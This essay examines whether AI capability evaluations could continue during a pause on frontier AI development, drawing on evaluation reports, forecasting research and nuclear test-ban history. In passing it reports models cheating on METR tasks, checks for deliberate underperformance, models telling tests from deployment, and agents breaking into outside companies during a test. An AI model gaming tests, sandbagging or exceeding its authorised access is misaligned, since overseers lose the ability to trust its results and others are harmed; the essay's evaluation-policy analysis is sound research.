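# Capability evaluations under a moratorium on frontier AI development

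## What a pause stops and what an evaluation does

A moratorium on frontier AI development, which most people call a pause, is a temporary ban on some of the work that produces the most capable AI models. It can come from a law, a treaty or a promise by the companies. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached. Advocates of a pause usually want it to last until researchers understand the risks of such models well enough to proceed. Much of that understanding has to come from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do.

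An evaluation, however, requires someone to run a model, often to modify it, and for some questions to train it first, which the pause may forbid. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, raised this problem in a debate that Shapira hosted and transcribed as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball argued that people cannot determine by speculation whether a superintelligent system is safe, and that someone must build it "to some extent" and study it in a constrained setting. Under a ban, he said, only a specially sanctioned group could do so, and he feared that the group would become a monopoly or a global governmental cartel.

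Ball has since joined OpenAI, and in July 2026 he was among the 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies who signed a letter on slowing development. Zvi reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown now. Those tools would have to include rules on testing.

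### Making and running a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build a frontier model. Pre-training comes first and costs the most. Developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the strengths of the connections inside it) whenever it makes errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training covers all later training, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises others. Inference means running a trained model without changing its parameters. Developers also surround the model with software, known as scaffolding, that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

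According to the same assessment, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger pre-training runs. A pause on pre-training alone would therefore let much of this progress continue. This shift also complicates testing, because evaluators also use further training and more computation per answer to find out how much a model can do.

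The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines one as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", the format in which computers approximate real numbers. A multiplication is one such operation. A run's FLOP figure is the total number of operations, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest run in another Epoch AI summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 24 times as much, or roughly two years' growth at the fivefold annual rate that the group estimates for the period since 2020.

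These numbers are less certain than they look. Epoch AI can calculate the total when a developer publishes either the size of the model and its training data or the hardware and how long it ran. Otherwise it often infers the figure from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when the group checked it against known cases. FLOP also measure only how much computation went into training, and two models with the same total can differ widely in ability, which is one reason to run evaluations.

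### One evaluation, step by step

One example is the set of biological weapons tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. Anthropic first chose which hazard to test for. It separates two levels of capability, help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with novel ones (CB-2), and here it wanted to know whether the model had reached CB-2.

Testers can't answer that by having the model help make a weapon, so they built tasks that stand in for parts of the work. *Section 2* of hugobowne's digest of Anthropic's published report lists several. More than a dozen experts probed the model and rated how much it would add to a weapon-maker's abilities. In a virology trial, the testers counted the critical failures in laboratory protocols produced with the model's help. In another exercise, judges assessed whether the model had contributed much to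 whole plans for a catastrophe and whether the plans would work.

The next step is elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Commercial models refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal does not show whether they could have complied. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5 when it checked whether the model could run a political influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary skill. The ordinary version refused, so testing it alone would have shown the model's tendency to refuse but not its capability.

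Outside evaluators depend on the developer for such versions. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a version it called "railfree", and access to the model's raw reasoning. Anthropic has tested its own models earlier in training. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of dangerous-capability tests on two partly trained snapshots as well as the final and helpful-only versions. Anthropic then had another model read 1,000 transcripts from those tests for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. A training pause would leave evaluators the finished models and any saved snapshots, but it would produce no snapshots of a successor.

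Protocols from the Mythos Preview trial averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and none was complete. The newest model did best, but Opus 4.5 beat its successor, so the three scores don't show a steady trend. Scoring rules can matter even more than tasks. METR's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol if METR counts cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. The higher value is outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

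The last step is to compare the results with a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2. It concluded the same of the later Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear judgment" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The threshold can also change. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi complains that Anthropic had narrowed its description of the novel-weapons threat from significantly helping attackers in general to replacing the scarce expertise of leading specialists. Anthropic's system card, its published report on the model's tests, presented the change as a clarification. I think Zvi is right, because making a threshold harder to reach means the same scores can produce a different verdict.

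A success on a well-built task shows that the model has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to elicit it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that test results do not reliably predict risk in actual use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real deployment.

### Four things a pause may stop

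Proposals for a pause differ in whether they halt release, training, research or a company's internal use of its models. How much testing can continue depends on which of these they halt.

A pause on release keeps a model from customers and the public while its developer continues to work with it. Evaluations continue during the pause, and passing them usually becomes the condition for release. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes an international agency that would approve deployments after model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, but it warns against relying on evaluations alone. A release pause does not address dangers that arise inside the company, where the model already exists.

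*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, is the best-known appeal for a pause. It called on all AI labs to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. It said explicitly that this did not mean a pause on AI development in general. It called for research to focus on making existing systems safer, more interpretable and more robust, and for outside experts to audit new safety protocols. The wording does not rule out testing GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute's newsletter cited OpenAI's published risk assessment of GPT-4 as a reason for the pause.

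The letter does not define "more powerful," so it is unclear whether the pause would apply to an evaluator who fine-tunes GPT-4 to bring out its full ability, which might produce a somewhat more powerful system. PauseAI's proposal, which would halt training as well as restrict release, defines the term as having more than 10¹² parameters, using more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or having capabilities that developers expect to exceed GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 itself took twice that many FLOP, so even a repeat of GPT-4 would exceed the limit. The capability test raises another problem, because someone must apply it to a model that does not exist yet.

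Companies can also stop training voluntarily. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into outside companies during a test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A pause on research would affect evaluations more than a pause on training alone, because designing an evaluation is research. The US think tank IFP proposes identifying the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks and, past a threshold, steering computing power and staff away from them. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would restrict research as well as training. Under either approach, much depends on whether a new elicitation method counts as restricted research. A technique that makes a model perform at its best in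 a test may also make it perform better for customers.

A rule that restricts internal use can stop evaluation without mentioning it. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, includes a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models, including internal ones. One way to enforce the halt would be to make companies use their computing power only for inference for outside customers and leave the rest idle. Read literally, that would bar a company from testing its own model, since a test is inference for the company's own purposes. An outside evaluator could perhaps continue as a paying customer, though customers do not normally get helpful-only versions. The AI Futures Project would like to reserve some computing power for safety research during such a halt, but expects that it will be hard to distinguish from capabilities work.

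Whether a pause needs evaluations also depends on how it defines its limit. *AI breakout time* lists several options, including a freeze at the current frontier, a dangerous-capability threshold, and caps on chips or training computation. An inspector can check a cap on chips without running a model, but a capability threshold can't be enforced without evaluations to measure capability.

### The superintelligence statement

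The 2023 letter set a minimum period, while the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement set conditions (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 22 October 2025). Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. It also cites a US poll in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

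A poll can measure public support, but the scientific condition is harder to assess because the statement does not specify what evidence would produce a consensus or who may gather it. Ball raised this objection in an exchange that Zvi reprints in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He wrote that he would have kept silent about a call never to build superintelligence, but the "until proven safe" element worried him because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. Zvi, who signed the statement, replied that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe and that the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, denied that the proposal was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

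Max Tegmark, the institute's president, gave the fullest answer in the debate with Ball. He would put the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do with medicines and nuclear reactors. The medical example rather supports Ball, because a clinical trial tests a drug that already exists. But a reactor's designers, as Tegmark described the law, must calculate a sufficiently low risk of meltdown before they may start building, and a prohibition on AI development would need that kind of evidence. Such a calculation depends on knowing how the parts behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the inner workings of AI models remain poorly understood and that new capabilities sometimes appear unpredictably, so no one can yet make an equivalent calculation for a superintelligence.

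Capability evaluations can provide only part of the evidence needed for consensus that people could control a superintelligence. They can show that an existing model is too weak to cause a given harm, which is a good reason to call that model safe, but not evidence that a much stronger one would be. Consensus would also require evidence about how superintelligent systems behave and whether safeguards hold.

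There are three views on whether evaluations can continue during a pause. The first is that they can, because most tests only run existing models, and a well-drafted rule can permit this while forbidding the training of stronger ones. The second is that this works only for existing models, because their successors may have abilities that no current model shows, and testing a successor would require building it, which the pause forbids. The third is that any exemption becomes a way to continue development, because a company can label almost any training run or experiment as testing. The AI Futures Project draws on both the first and third views in its proposal to limit which models companies may use for AI research. It would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game.

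## Deciding which risks can be measured without building a new model

Whether evaluators can test for a risk during a pause depends mainly on whether the model that would pose it exists yet. Anyone drafting an exemption can therefore sort risks into three groups. Group A contains the hazards of existing models as they stand, which evaluators can measure by running inference on those models. Group B contains what existing models could do if modified, which evaluators can measure only by post-training the models. Group C contains the hazards of models nobody has trained, which evaluators can only forecast.

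### Sorting a risk question

The worry that AI might help someone build a biological weapon doesn't fit any group yet, because it names no model. The first step is to turn it into questions about a particular model, kind of user and harm. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky 2024, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) breaks this worry into questions such as which parts of weapons production AI could improve, how much it could help each type of attacker, and how to stop attackers from stealing a model and fine-tuning it.

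The next step is to ask whether the model exists, meaning that someone holds its parameters. Unreleased models and snapshots saved during training count. If nobody holds the parameters, the question belongs in Group C. Otherwise, the last step is to ask whether the harm depends on changing them. If it does, as with a stolen and retrained model, the question belongs in Group B. A question about a model with better tools belongs in Group A, because tools and scaffolding don't change the parameters.

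| Risk question | Group | What evaluators must do |
|---|---|---|
| Can Claude Mythos Preview carry out expert-level hacking? | A: existing model | Run it on hacking exercises |
| Do current models help novices with laboratory work relevant to making viruses? | A: existing model | Run them with human participants |
| Could a thief fine-tune a current model into a better weapons assistant? | B: modified model | Train a copy further, then test it |
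| Could a model with ten times the training computation of today's largest do AI research unaided? | C: untrained model | Forecast from smaller or earlier models |
| Could people control a superintelligence? | C: untrained model | Reason from much weaker systems |

Enough post-training turns an existing model into what is in effect a new frontier model, so the boundary between modified and new models is blurred. One workable way to draw it is by the budget of whoever the risk question is about. If a thief or a small company could afford the modification, evaluators should treat the result as a version of the existing model. If only a frontier developer could afford it, making the modified model is what the moratorium is meant to stop.

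### Gaps in the measurement of existing models

Inference alone can reveal a lot about a model's hacking ability. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses exercises in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview now succeeds on them 73% of the time. AISI averages results over five runs per model, each using up to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words), which takes a good deal of computation but no training.

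Other hacking tests have become too easy. Cybench is a public set of 40 challenges from professional hacking competitions, of which Anthropic ran 35. According to *Section 3* of hugobowne's digest of Anthropic's report, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved all 35, so Cybench can't show which is better at hacking. Zvi complains that Anthropic's models are improving faster than its formal testing. He argues that if a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should either presume that the model has the ability or admit that the tests weren't good enough.

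METR's time horizon has a similar ceiling. To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the human time to the model's chance of success. To find the task length at which that chance falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that are too long for the model. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But since May, when METR published its result for an early version of Mythos Preview, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

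Results near the ceiling are doubtful too. Errors in the human completion times probably inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models. In a March analysis, METR (2026) estimated that one way of correcting for these errors would cut those horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. The horizons also mainly describe software work. METR (2026) notes that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A long horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can help in a laboratory.

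Measuring how much AI helps novices with laboratory work requires participants and a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

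This is weak evidence that the models were harmless, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Their other results suggest a modest benefit. The people with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

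The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that could have raised or lowered the result. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But the participants had only four hours' training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to one. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

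The trial's last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. Two days later METR added two models to its chart that no participant had used, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Whether a pause would let measurement catch up

Delays like this suggest an argument for a pause. If developers stopped producing new models, evaluators could finish measuring the ones they have. The argument is sound for slow experiments. The biology trial took nearly eight months from first session to publication. During a pause, its results would still have described the strongest models at publication, and the organisers could have used what they learned about success rates to plan a larger trial on the same models.

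Evaluators lack staff and tasks as well as time. The computer runs for one time-horizon measurement should take about a day, but METR needs at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people must check suspected cheating by hand. METR says its capacity is limited, and after the May update it still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A pause of a few months would be long enough to clear such a backlog, but it would not raise the 16-hour ceiling unless someone also wrote longer tasks and paid experts to attempt them. Thirty new tasks of 40 hours each, with three experts per task, would take 3,600 hours of skilled work before anyone ran a model on them.

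A model's measured ability can also rise long after its training has ended. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The model fixed about 33% of them with simple tools, while another developer's more elaborate set-up reached 62.2% with the same model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that models re-tested in February 2026 scored significantly higher after Epoch AI upgraded its scaffolding, test environments and token limits. Evaluators who measured a model in the first month of a pause might have to measure it again in the twelfth, even though its parameters had not changed.

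If the pause lets developers keep improving their models through post-training, evaluators will still struggle to keep up with new versions. If it bars such improvements, and someone pays for longer tasks and larger trials, evaluators could learn much more about existing models than they know now.

### What modification can add

Even a thorough test of an existing model can miss what a modest amount of further training would add. In the biology trial, participants struggled with a DNA assembly task, partly because the general-purpose models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology systems with specialised training on genomic data and laboratory protocols, such as Biomni Lab, make significantly fewer of these errors. A risk assessment that covered only the general-purpose models would be out of date as soon as people could use the specialised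 ones.

Evaluators need a modified copy of a model to answer questions about how it would behave after modification. They might train a copy to show the worst it could do, or remove its refusals of dangerous requests. A pause that covered only pre-training would allow both, but a ban on all post-training would limit evaluators to modified copies the developer already had. A developer that expected such a ban could make and store a helpful-only version of each frontier model, with those refusals removed. Evaluators could then test that version by inference, which would move some questions from Group B to Group A.

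A harmless result would not rule out the risk, because an attacker with better data or a larger budget might succeed where the evaluators had not.

### Forecasting a model that nobody has trained

For a model that does not exist, forecasters have to extrapolate from ones that do. They are best at predicting loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Pimpale and colleagues use a standard formula for it, known as a scaling law:

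L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. The loss L falls as either grows, and approaches a floor E as both grow. Researchers estimate E and the other constants by training smaller models and fitting the formula to their losses.

People who worry about hazards care about what a model can do, which loss measures only indirectly. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 was an early attempt to predict performance on tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) list it among several attempts to predict task performance directly from a model's size, data or computation, and note that the relationship was often noisy. They also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict performance from loss instead. Only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the other 28, performance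 got worse with scale, rose and fell, followed no clear trend, or stayed flat before jumping. A sudden jump is the worst case for safety, because tests on small models would give no warning of it.

The 39% figure comes from ordinary tests of language and reasoning, so it doesn't estimate how often researchers could predict dangerous abilities. The pattern for a single task can also depend on who ran the experiment. Results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean trend in one research group's data but went up and down in another's, and the groups had used different numbers of answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho think better techniques may overcome some of these difficulties.

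Newer work has improved forecasts of loss more than forecasts of ability. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found scaling laws in models with as few as 4 million parameters, provided that researchers search hard for the best training settings. They could see no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, but got an accurate one with 256. The law held when they extrapolated by about a factor of ten. Over longer distances, small sampling errors grew, and different sets of runs gave very different values for the floor on loss. When they compared two model designs, the predicted winner at large scale depended on whether they assumed that both had the same floor.

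Lourie, Cho and colleagues also rely on a finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss. This finding is of limited use for forecasting hazards, because nobody has seen the abilities that come with a loss no model has yet reached. It also doesn't hold when the training data changes, so a forecast that assumes the old data may fail for a successor trained on new data.

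Most pauses on training would allow such experiments. Training a model with a billion parameters takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, using the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval only for those above 10²². But GPT-4 took roughly 175,000 times as much computation as that billion-parameter model, which is a very long way to extrapolate. The treaty's restrictions on research would be a bigger obstacle, because experiments that help researchers forecast a model's loss also help them design a better model.

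Pimpale and colleagues used frontier models instead of small ones. They fitted a straight line from the models' release dates to their Elo, a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers, and then an S-shaped curve from Elo to benchmark scores. In February 2025 they forecast results for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they made one forecast for simple tools and another for the best public set-ups.

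By the end of 2025 the actual results were available for comparison. Epoch AI reviewed a public forecasting survey and published the year's final scores for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. The software developer Simon Willison reported results on SWE-bench Verified with minimal tools. hugobowne's digest includes a Cybench score for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had measured by December.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Result | Source of result |
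|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple tools | 54% | 76.8% | Willison |
| SWE-bench Verified, best set-up | 87% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench, best set-up | 66% | 89% | *Section 3* |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | Epoch AI |

Three of the four forecasts were much too low. The comparison is rough, since the tools differed and the Cybench score leaves out five challenges, but these differences probably don't explain a gap of 23 percentage points. Other evidence also suggests that Cybench scores rose faster than forecast. Anthropic reported 76.5% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it allowed ten attempts at each challenge. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that progress on Cybench outpaced the survey participants' combined forecast too. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored the gains from using more computation per answer and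 might be too conservative.

Forecasters also overestimated progress. The median survey answer for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was too high, at 88%, though the median for RE-Bench, 1.1, was almost exactly right. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* describes a similar mistake. Its scenario had models at 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 90% around March 2026, with a range from October 2025 to September 2027. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September 2026. A range of almost two years may well contain the right date, but it is hard to use for planning a pause.

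Forecasts based on release dates would be even less useful during a pause. Release dates predict capability because developers normally add computation and improve their methods over time. If they stop, the formula will keep predicting progress that nobody has made. Forecasters would have to use training computation instead. When Pimpale and colleagues tested their methods against past results, replacing the date with computation doubled the Elo method's typical error, from about 10 percentage points to 20.

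### Whether safety research needs new models

Some people treat the weakness of these forecasts as a reason not to pause. Ball objects that someone must build a superintelligent system to find out whether it is safe, which is an argument about Group C, the models that nobody has trained. Karnofsky makes a similar argument more carefully. He writes that we may not be able to get well-founded, quantified answers about AI and weapons until systems that clearly pose the risk exist, and that the risk may be significant by then. He thinks mature risk management could take decades, and he doubts that it is realistic to delay AI development that long or to leave it unregulated in the meantime. He would rather companies adopt rough safety commitments early and revise them often.

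Scher and colleagues accept much of the premise but draw the opposite conclusion. They expect that far harder problems of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend) will appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, building such a system to study it is the experiment a pause most needs to prevent.

The case for new models is weaker when the research concerns existing models, modified or not. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have failed to stop today's models from lying to users, exploiting unintended solutions to their tasks, or giving in to jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's refusals. Researchers could work on those failures for years without a more capable model. However, they would not know whether a remedy that worked on a current model would work on a much stronger one, so the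 argument for new models still applies to that question.

One proposed compromise is to let development continue until models are close to being dangerous, then pause. Researchers would then have the most informative models they could safely study, since they can probably learn more about a dangerous ability from a model that almost has it than from one that is nowhere near it. This would improve the evidence from existing and modified models, but choosing when to pause requires forecasting what the next model will be able to do. A regulator who used the Cybench forecast to plan a pause for when models could solve two-thirds of the challenges would have aimed for January 2026. By then, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve almost nine-tenths. Regular testing would have revealed the error sooner, but only after a developer had trained the model.

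Scher and colleagues would stop much earlier, because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. Their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the estimated totals for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models, so evaluators could test models more capable than any that developers would at first be allowed to train. The low limit leaves a margin of error, which needs to be wider when forecasts are less reliable, but researchers would lose the chance to study models closer to the danger point.

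## Replacing or capping tests: nuclear and chemical weapons

Governments faced this conflict when they restricted nuclear tests and outlawed chemical weapons. They still wanted some of the knowledge that the forbidden work produced, to maintain old warheads and design better protection against nerve gas. They eventually agreed to ban all nuclear explosions and relied on simulations and experiments that don't cause one. For chemical weapons, they let each country keep making a small, declared amount of the banned agents.

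### Nuclear test limits before the comprehensive ban

The first treaty restricted where countries could test. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground explosions, largely because they could not agree on how to verify a ban. In *Unfinished Business*, a history published by the UN's disarmament research institute, Johnson (2009) argues that the treaty reduced fallout but did little for disarmament, because weapons scientists moved their tests underground and kept developing new designs.

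In 1974 the two superpowers capped underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive force of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty in 1976 set the same limit for civil explosions, such as those for large excavations. John Edmonds, who led the British delegation at later test-ban talks, thought the limit "imposed no serious limitation" on the superpowers' weapons development. A cap slows learning only if it is lower than the size useful experiments require, and 150 kilotons was higher than that.

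President Carter sought a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1977. His weapons laboratories said they needed occasional tests to be sure stockpiled warheads were safe and would work. Under pressure from them and the military, Carter cut the proposed length of the ban from five years to three and agreed to allow underground explosions of up to 100 pounds, partly "to keep weapon scientists up-to-date". The compromise disappointed the British and made the Soviets cynical, and campaigners refused to endorse it. The talks produced no treaty.

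### The dispute over very small explosions

Negotiations on a comprehensive ban opened in Geneva in January 1994. The five recognised nuclear powers all used the word "comprehensive" while privately bargaining over a list of "activities not prohibited". The main item was the hydronuclear experiment, in which a modified weapon starts a chain reaction but releases very little nuclear energy. The United States wanted to permit yields of up to 1.8 kg of TNT, Britain about 45 kg, Russia 10 tonnes and France 100 to 300 tonnes. China officially opposed any release of nuclear energy in a weapons test, but Johnson reports that it would have favoured a limit of perhaps 500 tonnes if the others insisted on one.

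These numbers differed so much partly because some countries could learn more than others from an explosion of the same size, so a single limit would have favoured whoever had the best instruments. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that Johnson co-founded, reported at the time that a 1.8 kg limit caused general dissatisfaction because US technology was thought able to yield considerable design information even at that level.

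In early 1995 the US Department of Energy asked JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the government, whether small nuclear tests would help to maintain the existing arsenal. In its report, *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), the panel answered for each size of explosion and gave little support to the smallest tests.

| Size of test | What it could show | JASON's view |
|---|---|---|
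| No self-sustaining chain reaction | How weapons materials behave under relevant conditions | Useful, and a treaty should allow it |
| Up to 1.8 kg | At best, that an accident would not cause a nuclear explosion | Limited value, since the device must be drastically altered |
| Up to 100 tonnes | Part of the early fission process | Partial and possibly misleading |
| Up to 500 tonnes | The start of a critical step in reaching full power | Some value, but only if tests continue |
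| Above about 10 kilotons | Whether a repair to a very serious fault works | Needed only if such a fault appears |

The case for the 500-tonne tests was the strongest. But a few years of them would not be enough, because engineers would later replace ageing parts and need to test the rebuilt weapons too. Drell and colleagues concluded that permitting such tests indefinitely would turn a comprehensive ban into a threshold treaty.

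Two physicists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, argued that explosions of 100 to 200 tonnes would also let a country partly check new weapon designs. Even much smaller experiments posed a problem for inspectors, since preparing a test site for them could look the same as preparing it for a forbidden explosion.

There was also political pressure to ban tests of any yield. In May 1995 the nuclear powers persuaded other countries to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, in a package that included a promise of "utmost restraint" on testing. China tested a bomb four days later. In June, France announced up to eight tests, and the Pentagon's interest in a 500-tonne limit became public. Many countries without nuclear weapons refused to accept any threshold, and people around the world boycotted French goods. France endorsed zero yield on 10 August,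 and President Clinton did so the next day.

Johnson gives much of the credit to protesters and to the campaigners who publicised the private talks. She was not a neutral observer, because she had coordinated Greenpeace's test-ban campaign. The timing doesn't show whether the protests or JASON's report had more influence, since the report came out during the protests, a week before Clinton's decision. The report's technical findings at least made a zero-yield ban easier to accept, because they meant that the United States would lose little by giving up the smallest explosions.

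Clinton attached conditions. The United States would fund its weapons laboratories, keep a basic ability to resume testing, and consider withdrawing from the treaty if officials could no longer certify a crucial type of weapon. Britain and Russia made similar reservations, so all three could withdraw if they no longer knew enough about their own weapons.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It does not define an explosion, so the zero-yield standard depends on how governments have publicly interpreted those words. The State Department interprets them as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, meaning one that grows over time.

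### What replaced the explosions

The ban is narrow in other ways. Germany and Sweden wanted to prohibit preparations for a test, but opponents replied that preparations would be hard to distinguish from legitimate work. Iran proposed closing the test sites, and the United States refused, saying they were also research laboratories. Indonesia tried to ban simulation. All three proposals failed, so the nuclear powers could still study their weapons by any method that did not involve an explosion.

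One method is the subcritical experiment, in which scientists use chemical explosives to imitate part of a nuclear explosion, but with too little plutonium to produce one, or with a substitute material (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). The United States had carried out 34 by August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), and officials plan to reach three a year by the end of the decade. Johnson writes that the Department of Energy's announcement of the programme in November 1995 undid much of the goodwill from the zero-yield decision, because other delegations doubted that the treaty would stop countries from improving their weapons.

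These experiments are part of a larger programme called stockpile stewardship. Laboratories measure how materials behave and age, and use the measurements to build computer models. They check the models against the results of old nuclear tests, then use the models to estimate each weapon's margin. The margin is the gap between the lowest performance they expect from the weapon and the lowest performance at which it would still work. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command separately assess whether the country needs to conduct a nuclear test.

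The models would be much less reliable without the old tests. The United States carried out 1,054 between 1945 and 1992, by its own count. In 1995 Drell and colleagues based their confidence in the arsenal on more than 1,000 tests, about 150 of them on modern weapon types during the previous 20 years. Fewer of these tests apply directly to current weapons than the total suggests. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that most tests were done to develop new designs, and that only a small fraction of the designs tested were identical to ones that entered the stockpile.

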